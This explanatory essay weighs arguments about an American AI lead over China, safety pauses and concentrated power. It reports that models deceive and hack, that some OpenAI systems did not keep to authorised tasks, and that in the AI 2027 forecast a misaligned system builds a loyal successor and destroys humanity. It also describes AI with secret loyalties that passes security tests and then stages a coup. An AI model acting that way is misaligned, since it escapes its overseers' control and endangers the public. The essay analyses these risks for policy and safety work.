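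Nobody loses control of the AI in either version. The bad version describes a close rivalry in which China's influence is growing, which is much milder than the permanent dictatorship Aschenbrenner fears. Anthropic's worry about lasting repression comes from a separate passage on replacing human enforcers, which uses the example of Xinjiang, where police already use facial recognition and biometric data to control Uyghurs. So the paper explains fairly concretely how the United States could lose influence, but says less about how a Chinese lead would become permanent.

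Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts:

- intelligence, meaning which countries build the most capable models;
- domestic adoption, meaning how well they use AI in their own companies and public services;
- global distribution, meaning whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on;
- resilience, meaning which countries stay politically stable while AI changes the economy.

Anthropic thinks the intelligence of models matters most, but that a country with slightly worse models could still win by using and selling them better. The company expects the contest to continue indefinitely.

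Anthropic's example of what a short lead can do is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Anthropic released it to selected partners in April 2026, and it helped Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had a defence. This example is more persuasive than the Gulf War because the AI system exists. But the advantage is temporary, since defenders can use the same kind of model to fix the flaws.

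The target of 12 to 24 months depends on chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Another study estimates that with tighter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The Huawei figures exclude the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent, as well as the chips that Google and Amazon make. They still suggest that Chinese chipmaking has not caught up as Aschenbrenner thought it might, although the few years he allowed are not yet over.

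China's models are only months behind, which is odd if the country is so short of chips. Anthropic attributes this to smuggling, foreign data centres and copying. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. But chips may also matter less than Anthropic believes, in which case closing every loophole would not produce the lead it wants.

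Anthropic answers that executives at top Chinese laboratories name the shortage of chips as their main constraint. These executives want to buy more chips, so they have a reason to say this. Anthropic uses similar reasoning to discount Chinese officials who call the controls futile, since it suspects them of trying to influence Washington. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, criticizes an "unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence" in the company's writing about China. China would probably be further behind without foreign chips, but a lead of 12 to 24 months is much less certain, and Anthropic says only that it "may be possible".

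### The American government's version

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the American side of the AI talks with China, has stated the leading-state view more bluntly than either Aschenbrenner or Anthropic. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) covers a speech he gave in New York in June. According to a Chinese account of the speech, 凤凰网's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), he ranked the risk of China getting ahead above safety problems and job losses. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* reports that he said in September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", and that America's defence budget would not protect the country.

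Bessent told CNBC that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI and "then roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In a post that Transformer quotes, he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". This is an unusual use of "safety", because it concerns who writes the rules. MIRI calls a system unsafe if nobody can control it.

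President Trump has gone further and denied that AI could escape control. He told a technology conference in September 2026 that "the robots will not be taking over" and called the idea a hoax, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He also said that month that winning the competition would itself help address the risks, according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

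In November Trump told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position". His interviewer reminded him that some industry leaders see a 10 percent chance of AI destroying humanity. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that he replied that China would have the technology anyway and that the risk was less real than people say. He thought the Justice Department could manage the risk, and said he had told the head of one large company to prepare for prison.

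The government's version differs from the others mainly in how it treats loss of control. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic think it is a real danger, and they want a lead partly to gain time for safety work. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax has no reason to give up any of his lead to reduce it.

The administration has taken some steps to address risk. According to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, the administration created a secret system that amounts to licensing for the most advanced American models, and used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. Bessent reportedly wanted his talks with China to cover how to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. That concern is about who uses AI, and it assumes that the AI obeys its user.

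Bessent came closer to addressing loss of control in a speech on 10 November. He said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). So the government does not ignore the risk completely, but this was one remark in a speech on trade and relations with China, and Trump had played down the risk two days earlier.

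### Chips, copying and talks

People who hold the leading-state view disagree about whether China should get American chips because they disagree about what the United States needs to lead in. Anthropic wants the United States to have the best models, so it would deny China the chips to build them. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", Transformer reports. By that definition, it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to be pushed into making its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agrees. Bessent has sided with Anthropic on this point, telling a House committee that it is "very important" to keep advanced chips from other countries, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

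They agree more about distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and wants Congress to make clear that the practice is illegal. Bessent called distillation "a polite scientific word for steal". In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American models since late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government might have known about it, The Straits Times reports.

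The administration has been slower to act. It considered measures against Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but American technology companies objected. By September it had taken no such measures, according to the Center for American Progress, and its licensing system did not cover these models, so they faced fewer restrictions in the United States than American models did.

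Aschenbrenner thinks a safety treaty would fail while the race is close. He argues that Cold War treaties worked because each side kept thousands of warheads and gained little by secretly building a few more. But if a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a country that cheats could win everything. He would therefore wait until the United States was clearly going to win and then offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

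This plan has two problems. A country with a decisive advantage could break its promise whenever it liked, and the CCP would know that. The offer would also come when, as Katzke and Futerman argue, China has a motive to attack. Aschenbrenner sees this danger and hopes the deal would prevent a last-ditch strike. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might also move against Taiwan.

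Anthropic thinks talks go best when the United States has a large lead, and Bessent doubts that China would talk at all if it were ahead. The two governments agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents when the United States led by only about half a year. The agreement is therefore no evidence that a lead of 12 to 24 months is necessary, and nobody knows whether China would have refused if the two countries had been level.

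### Whether a lead means domination

Bauschard calls Amodei's reasoning about China an "incomplete link chain", a debating term for an argument with missing steps. One problem with the reasoning is that different countries can lead in different things. The United States could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics while China has AI in more factories, cars and hospitals. A lead in models can also disappear with the next release. In the summer of 2025, there wasn't even agreement on which of two models was smarter, according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025).

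Bauschard would look for specific capabilities that change what one country can do to another. If Chinese AI could break into American weapons systems and American AI could not detect or repair the damage, the danger would be serious whichever country topped the rankings.

Anthropic's paper answers part of this by stating the lead in months, separating better models from wider use, and giving Mythos Preview as a specific case. Bauschard's other point is that manufacturing counts as well as models. Aschenbrenner's reply is that AI will automate the factory work. That reply is weaker against China than it sounds, because a country with more factories, engineers and electricity may be able to automate faster.

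The step from a lead to domination remains the hardest to support. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that allows domination in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Advocates of racing seldom use the term, as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out, though Aschenbrenner's argument needs something close to the idea. Anthropic's argument can rest on a weaker claim. If a Chinese lead merely shifted the balance of power and helped dictators elsewhere stay in office, that would be a good reason to want an American lead, but a poor reason to accept a substantial risk of extinction to get one. Whether a lead would bring domination therefore matters when deciding whether to accept that risk.

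Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's September essay, which warns that AI may escape human control but treats Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. But in a passage that Bauschard himself quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk misalignment and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies militarily. So Amodei thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous whether or not China keeps control of its AI, which removes the contradiction. However, the risk of misalignment makes a Chinese lead more dangerous than an American one only if American companies are better at avoiding it, which Amodei assumes.

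### Who profits from the race

Many of the people who warn about China make money from the response. Transformer traces this pattern to 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had a secret project to build human-level AI and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". Scale AI had won a Defense Department deal worth $249 million. Soon after publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

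Companies also cite competition with China to argue against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The head of a technology trade group, quoted in Lawfare, called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws "important in the race against China".

Anthropic also has interests here, since export controls hold back its Chinese competitors and a law against distillation would protect its product. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic.

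Transformer accepts that some advocates have sincere and legitimate concerns. Commercial motives also lead companies to opposite positions, since Nvidia tells Washington that America wins by selling to China, while Anthropic tells it the reverse. The companies' profits are a good reason to check their claims about chips and Chinese progress against other sources. But the profits don't show whether a Chinese lead would be dangerous, because companies would repeat a profitable warning just as eagerly whether it was true or false.

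Transformer raises a stronger objection, that China may not be racing. Beijing's main AI plan does not mention superintelligence and concentrates on spreading useful AI through the economy. Aschenbrenner replies that the CCP will change course once it sees what the technology can do, and that the United States should already be well ahead by then. Anthropic's four fronts provide another reply, since a government that only wants AI in every factory and police station could still gain a great deal of power from it.

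## The view that a lead over China is needed to build AI safely

Some people want a lead over China mainly because it would give developers time for safety work. They think loss of control and a rival's victory are both grave dangers, and that policy can guard against both. In their view, a developer that is level with its rivals has to train and release models as fast as they do, while one that is well ahead can use some of its lead to stop and test or repair a model, and still be ahead when it starts again.

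A lead over China helps make AI safe only if it lasts as long as the safety work takes and the leader spends it on that work. The effort to get ahead must also not speed up the rival, and the leader must be more careful than whoever comes second. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley puts rough numbers on this last condition. If a developer thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of going well in its own hands and 60 percent in anyone else's, then by its own estimate, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The reasoning is sound, but every developer can make the same flattering estimate of itself.

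### From the pacing letter to Amodei's plan

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.

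The Institute for Progress, the American think tank where Fist and Khan work, is unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm. It would have the government decide in advance at what point automated AI research becomes severely risky, and give any company that passed that point incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the AI it already has. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, lists steps worth taking even if the danger turns out to be small. One is to extend the lead over China, both "to buy more time to manage risks" and to gain leverage in negotiations. Another, set out in the institute's full report, is a consortium of government and industry to build technology for checking that others keep an agreement.

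Amodei went further in his September essay and called for a slowdown. He had thought proposals to pause AI in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He writes that studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The start of recursive self-improvement and the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident changed his mind. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can use them to learn how such behaviour arises. He believes an extra year or two of this work, before models become critically capable, would greatly reduce the risk.

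His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own employees, so that they could check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help to do this, because competition law restricts such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

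The second step matters because an individual company could slow down only briefly without losing its lead. In a passage of his second essay that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that stopped for half a year would fall behind another American company before any Chinese company caught up.

According to Bauschard's summary of Amodei's essay, democracies can slow down only as much as their companies' lead over CCP-associated projects allows. Amodei therefore wants to widen that lead by holding China back. The Indian Express reports that he backs tighter export controls and stronger protection against theft and distillation. He argues that a wider lead over the next three to five years could give both sides more room to negotiate limits.

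He would start those negotiations with narrow agreements. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece by Aditya Sinha, describes four levels of agreement: a ban on AI help with biological weapons, testing before release, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and a full pause. Amodei models the speed limit on SALT, the Cold War talks that capped nuclear missiles. Sinha objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

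Sinha also complains that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. These aims are compatible if China slows down more. If controls cut Chinese progress to 70 percent of its normal speed, American companies could also work at 70 percent and keep their lead indefinitely. Timing is a bigger difficulty, because Amodei fears a dangerous swarm could appear within six to twelve months, and extra bargaining power that takes three to five years to build would come too late to help.

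In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. Pacing would require companies to meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). For the speed limit, he suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. He still wanted talks with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz reports that he supported three bills to tighten control of chips.

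Amodei again rejected stopping or pausing AI development, for three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. A pause that included China would remove only the first of these reasons. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support such a pause, because the answer would show how much of his opposition depends on China.

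### How long a lead lasts

Most recent estimates put China about seven months behind the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that average gap by comparing the release dates of American and Chinese models of similar ability. Yusuf Mahmood gave the same figure in testimony to the House committee on the CCP. ChinaTalk suggests adding two months, because American companies often use their best models internally for some time before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Most of these estimates are well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes tighter controls could secure.

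If the United States has a seven-month lead and stops all work on more capable models while China continues at its usual speed, China draws level after seven months. If American companies work at half speed instead, they lose half a month of lead every month, and China takes 14 months to draw level. The total delay to American work is seven months in both cases. In general, working at a fraction *r* of normal speed for *T* months uses up (1 − *r*) × *T* months of lead.

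Now suppose planners choose a halt of five months, which should leave a lead of two, and their estimate is wrong by three months in either direction:

| Actual lead | Longest full halt | Longest period at half speed | After a five-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | China is 1 month ahead |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | United States is 2 months ahead |
| 10 months | 10 months | 20 months | United States is 5 months ahead |

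If the actual lead is four months, the planners let China move ahead, and they may not find out until a Chinese company releases its next model. If it is ten months, they stay ahead but forgo three months of safety work that they had time for. Someone who wants to be sure of keeping a two-month lead has to plan for the low estimate, which leaves only two months for a halt. An error of three months is quite possible, since Amodei's own range spans six months.

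Leads can also shrink quickly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that, on one measure, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power.

But simple subtraction may also understate the lead, because Chinese companies learn from American ones. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Chinese companies distill American models, copy methods that American companies have already tested, and buy training data once it has become cheap. The Institute for Progress estimates that American laboratories' advantage in computing power, about 16 to 1, should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half. When American companies slow down,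 Chinese companies have less to copy and slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down alone and stay ahead.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses a mathematical model to estimate how large this effect could be. A Chinese-style follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The 12 months is an assumption, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. To match it, Gan has the follower get 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader. But if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months. If Gan's assumptions are roughly right, export controls more than double the time that a halted leader has, which supports the part of Amodei's plan that concerns chips.

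Gan also models how much safety research in that time would reduce the danger. In the model, *m* months of research at the normal rate multiply the danger at every later level of capability by e^(−0.086*m*). Seven months would cut it to about 55 percent of what it would have been, and four months only to about 71 percent, so overestimating the lead by three months would leave the danger considerably higher than expected. These percentages are illustrative, because Gan chose the rate to match another judgment by the AI Futures Project, that strict safety rules could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40.

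It is hard to decide when to use the lead. In Gan's model, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of an 18-month burst of progress, which favors saving the lead until then, but a delay at that stage lets the follower catch up with very capable AI of its own. Gan tested two rules, a monthly limit on risk and a delay before companies use new models for research. Both made the leader's AI safer but raised the total risk to the world. The second rule resembles Amodei's waiting period. The result assumes that the follower keeps racing, which is the situation Amodei says he is planning for.

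### What safety rules cost

Much of the American debate concerns rules far milder than a halt. Scott Alexander estimates what such rules would cost in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He looks at laws that require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results. He guesses that the testing might cost $25 million, compared with $25 billion or more to train a future model. People at AI companies told him that delays and added complexity would bring the total closer to 1 percent of training costs. He allows another 1 percent for future rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

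If the United States could train a model ten times larger than China's best before these rules, it could train one about 9.8 times larger afterwards. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in computing gives a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of the advantage adds the same amount of time, the rules would shorten that lead by three to six days. By contrast, he cites an estimate that large chip sales to China could reduce the American advantage from 10–30 times to about twice China's computing. On the same assumption, that would leave a lead of four to seven months.

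Alexander adds that some safety rules could lengthen the lead. Securing data centres to stop AI from escaping also protects them from Chinese spies, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. His calculation is a good answer to the claim that testing and disclosure would lose the race. It does not cover rules meant to slow development, and he accepts that much stricter rules could one day make the objection about China relevant.

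Amodei's waiting period is a rule of that stricter kind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, where he works. If the wait of 60 to 90 days applied to every model improvement from January 2027, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. An American lead of seven months could cover these delays even if China did not slow down, but a lead of four months might not.

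### Whether the lead is long enough

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. A seven-month lead allows seven months of delay, or perhaps a year if Chinese companies depend on American ones as much as Gan assumes. Getting the rest of that time would require slowing China down or reaching an agreement with it.

Lifland thinks that even two years would be too short. His group thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would have American companies resume only if the talks failed and the CCP seemed determined to race. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States tried to slow China down.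 So Lifland also wants to use up the lead, but as a fallback. His main disagreement with Amodei is about how long alignment will take. The lead is enough if alignment needs six more months, with an agreement as a useful extra, but every lead that anyone has proposed is far too short if it needs ten years.

The same group's best-known work, the fictional forecast *AI 2027* (2025), has two endings that differ in how an American company uses its lead. The company finds evidence that its most advanced system is misaligned while a Chinese rival is only about two months behind. In the "race" ending, a committee of company leaders and officials decides to carry on. The system designs a successor loyal to it, gains influence over the economy and the armed forces, and eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts the system, brings in outside researchers and returns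 to more transparent models. The government gives the company its American competitors' computing power, so it can slow down without falling behind.

The company has the same lead in both endings, and people survive only in the one where the committee decides to slow down. Even then, a small group ends up controlling a superintelligence, and the scenario's writers said they did not recommend this path. The slowdown succeeds within months. Lifland thinks real alignment work would take far longer, so the happier ending is a poor guide to how much time a small lead could provide.

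### Whether developers would spend it

A company with a lead can also use it to win customers, raise money, or get further ahead. Events in 2026 give some evidence of which of these uses companies choose.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This follows from the view that only a leader can be cautious, but it removes the promise to pause in a close race, when companies are most hurried and most need to stop. Amodei says that leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have the lead it requires for a pause.

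Anthropic did, however, delay its next model. Amodei says the company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. He calls the delay "very substantial" in such a close race and says no incident prompted it.

It is less clear how much the delay slowed Anthropic down. Other research continued in the meantime, and Lifland's group estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Evaluators with full access could settle that, but Mowshowitz says companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade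 secrets. Anthropic also agreed to try a 14-day waiting period. Lifland estimates that this would have a larger effect if the company kept it up, delaying the automation of AI research by about two weeks.

OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a release in 2026 after its systems misbehaved. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model that had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

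These pauses show that a leading company will accept delays even with American competitors close behind. But OpenAI paused after failures it could see. The argument for a lead depends on developers stopping for months over dangers that have not yet appeared. Anthropic's delay is the nearest example, but it was short. Companies would also not decide alone. A government that regards loss of control as a hoax might press them to carry on, and could use the lead for weapons or trade.

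### Whether China would speed up

Pursuing a lead defeats its own purpose if it makes China hurry. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States risks provoking it to do so. They recommend that the United States improve safety both alone and with others. Bauschard makes a similar point about Amodei's plan, arguing that Beijing could take what Americans regard as a margin of safety as a sign that its time to act is running out.

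The danger depends partly on how the United States gets its lead. If American companies go faster, they give Chinese companies more to copy. In Gan's model, the follower closes about 11 percent of the gap each month by copying, so doubling the gap doubles what it gains from copying. Going faster also uses up the time that the lead was supposed to provide. The remaining option is to hold China back, which Amodei prefers.

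Export controls can push China to work harder on making its own chips. Alexander discusses the argument that this is now something like China's fifth priority, and that a very large American lead might make it the first. He replies that people who want to keep the lead small to avoid alarming China cannot consistently oppose safety rules on the grounds that the rules might shrink it. His reply shows that some of his opponents are inconsistent, but not that China would accept a large American lead without reacting. He also doubts that cheap American chips would stop China from developing its own, because it has long wanted to be self-sufficient.

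A large enough lead might also invite sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a rival's AI project threatens national security if it succeeds, because the rival could dominate other countries, and also if the rival loses control of it. They therefore expect any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance to face cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They still want countries to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI, and to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors.

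If they are right, a lead can be too long for safety as well as too short. It has to be long enough to allow a slowdown, but not so long that China expects to lose everything. Nobody has worked out the upper limit, or whether Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months is below it.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in deterrence because, unlike a race, it slows both sides down. But they argue that it is unlikely to stop progress for good and could escalate into war. They also point out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missiles. Protecting model weights from Chinese spies, which every version of the plan for a lead requires, could therefore make a crisis more dangerous.

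*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a more general model of when two self-interested countries would pause. The outcome depends on the gap between them, how much the winner gains, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how uncertain the technology is. In the first case, both pause. In the second, both race even though they expect a mutual race to end in ruin. The third is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. In the fourth, which Sinha calls "Subversion", the leader pauses while the country behind races to overtake it. Sinha thinks Amodei is planning for this case.

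According to Sinha, the way out of this fourth case in the model is for the country behind to become more afraid of a catastrophe. Cutting off its chips does not make it more afraid. Chip controls can still give the leading country more time, as Gan's model suggests, but they give China no new reason to stop. Sinha counts three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's first essay and one sentence on sharing AI incident data with Beijing. Sharing that data would barely reduce the lead, and the two governments already have a channel for it.

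## The view that concentrated power is the danger, whoever holds it

In practice, the executives of a few companies and the officials who can give them orders control a country's lead in AI. Some people therefore think the contest between the United States and China should not be the main worry. They accept that developers may keep control of superintelligence, but fear that whoever directs it could then rule everyone else, whether from Washington, Beijing or a company's head office. Knowing that an American company built the system would not be enough to tell us who gives it orders or whether anyone could stop them.

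This worry predates today's AI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) treats a small group using AI to gain power over everybody else as a more likely threat than the war between machines and humanity seen in films. Katzke and Futerman raise the same worry when they argue that winning the race could end American democracy.

### How a small group could take over

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote a report on AI-enabled coups for Forethought, a research group in Oxford. A coup, like a dictatorship, normally depends on many people who can refuse to help. They argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence in three ways.

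The simplest way for a president or general to seize power would be to replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him, much as Aschenbrenner imagines a dictator doing. He would not have to hide anything beforehand, because buying AI systems like these looks like ordinary modernisation.

Another way is to build in a secret loyalty. The head of an AI project could have a system trained to serve him while appearing to serve its customers. Military robots with such a loyalty might pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army deployed them. Inspecting the finished product might not reveal the loyalty, since nobody can yet read a model's weights to learn its goals. The system could also pass the loyalty on to a successor it helped to build.

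The last is exclusive access. A few people might be the only ones able to use an AI with superhuman skill in hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, and they could use it to gain power gradually until they were strong enough for a coup. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their own models before release, describes a scenario in which an executive and a handful of trusted researchers get unrestricted, unsupervised use of the company's next system and begin to use it for their own ends. An insider or outsider who stole the model could do the same. American companies keep their best models to themselves for about two months, which matters little at today's pace of progress but could matter a great deal if AI were improving itself.

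These arguments concern what future systems would make possible, and are not evidence that anyone is planning a coup. Replacing an army would take a huge number of working robots, which no country has. A few people with exclusive access to an AI system that was brilliant at hacking and propaganda would not need robots at first, but it is harder to see how they would overcome an army that was still human. Secret loyalties also require developers to be good at giving a system a precise goal, which MIRI doubts they can do.

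That doubt connects the two dangers. Someone staging a coup with AI would have to trust the AI with weapons and government offices while removing the people who might have kept it in check. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, it would already have most of what it needed to take over. People who mainly fear loss of control therefore have their own reason to want safeguards against coups.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies write and enforce rules against using their AI for coups, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share the strongest models with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. The United States could do all of this without China's cooperation.

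### Amodei's list of who might seize power

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei ranks the groups that might use AI to seize or entrench power. He considers their access to AI, their existing political power, and their history of repression. The CCP comes first because it combines strong AI with an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come next, followed by undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and then AI companies.

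Amodei wants democracies to have AI strong enough to defeat autocracies, but he warns that democracies, like an immune system, could turn on the people they protect. He says they should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He would allow autonomous weapons under close scrutiny, and his main fear about them is that one person or a small group could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

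He does not think existing law is enough. He writes that it would probably be constitutional for the American government to record conversations in public places on a vast scale. Until now nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens.

The order of Amodei's list is open to question. Ranked by access to AI alone, American companies would come first, since they build the best models and use them before anyone else. Amodei puts them last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and because much of what they would have to do to build an autocracy is illegal. These are good reasons to doubt that a company could take over alone, but they are weaker if the company supplies the software for an army or works with a president who has stopped enforcing the law. Amodei says the links between companies and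 government need watching, and admits it is awkward for him, as the head of an AI company, to rank the danger from AI companies.

His essay of June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, contains more detailed proposals for limiting the American state:

- Autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, should answer to courts and legislators as well as to commanders. A court or legal panel might hold an off switch.
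- The government should not be allowed to use fully autonomous weapons against people at home.
- Congress should stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk from companies and analysing it for surveillance.
- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them.

He also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but only for four specific risks and with protection against political favouritism. He suggests stronger internal checks for companies, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. He worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

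The proposals on weapons deal directly with replacement, because they give courts a way to interrupt the chain of command. They would do little against a secret loyalty, since a drone that secretly obeyed its manufacturer might also ignore the off switch, so they would need the audits that Davidson and colleagues recommend. They also depend on judges and legislators willing to use their powers against a president.

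### Altman's two dangers

In a September post, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, named the two ways AI could go very badly, without ranking them (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). Humans might lose control of AI, or it might give enormous power to one person, company or country. He wants a "narrow middle path" on which neither happens.

Avoiding both dangers is hard because a measure against one can make the other worse. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, it kept a powerful hacking tool away from criminals, but it also decided by itself who would have it. MIRI's treaty would give governments new powers to monitor chips and researchers. If the best models are spread widely, no single group can monopolise them, but more people can misuse them or lose control of them.

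Altman thinks fear of losing control could itself lead to concentrated power. In August, according to SiliconANGLE, he said some people are so nervous about the risk that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". The article's writer took this as a dig at Amodei. Altman prefers several competing AI efforts, according to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*. Competition makes it harder for any one company to take over, but it also makes companies hurry, and it would not stop a government that could give orders to all of them.

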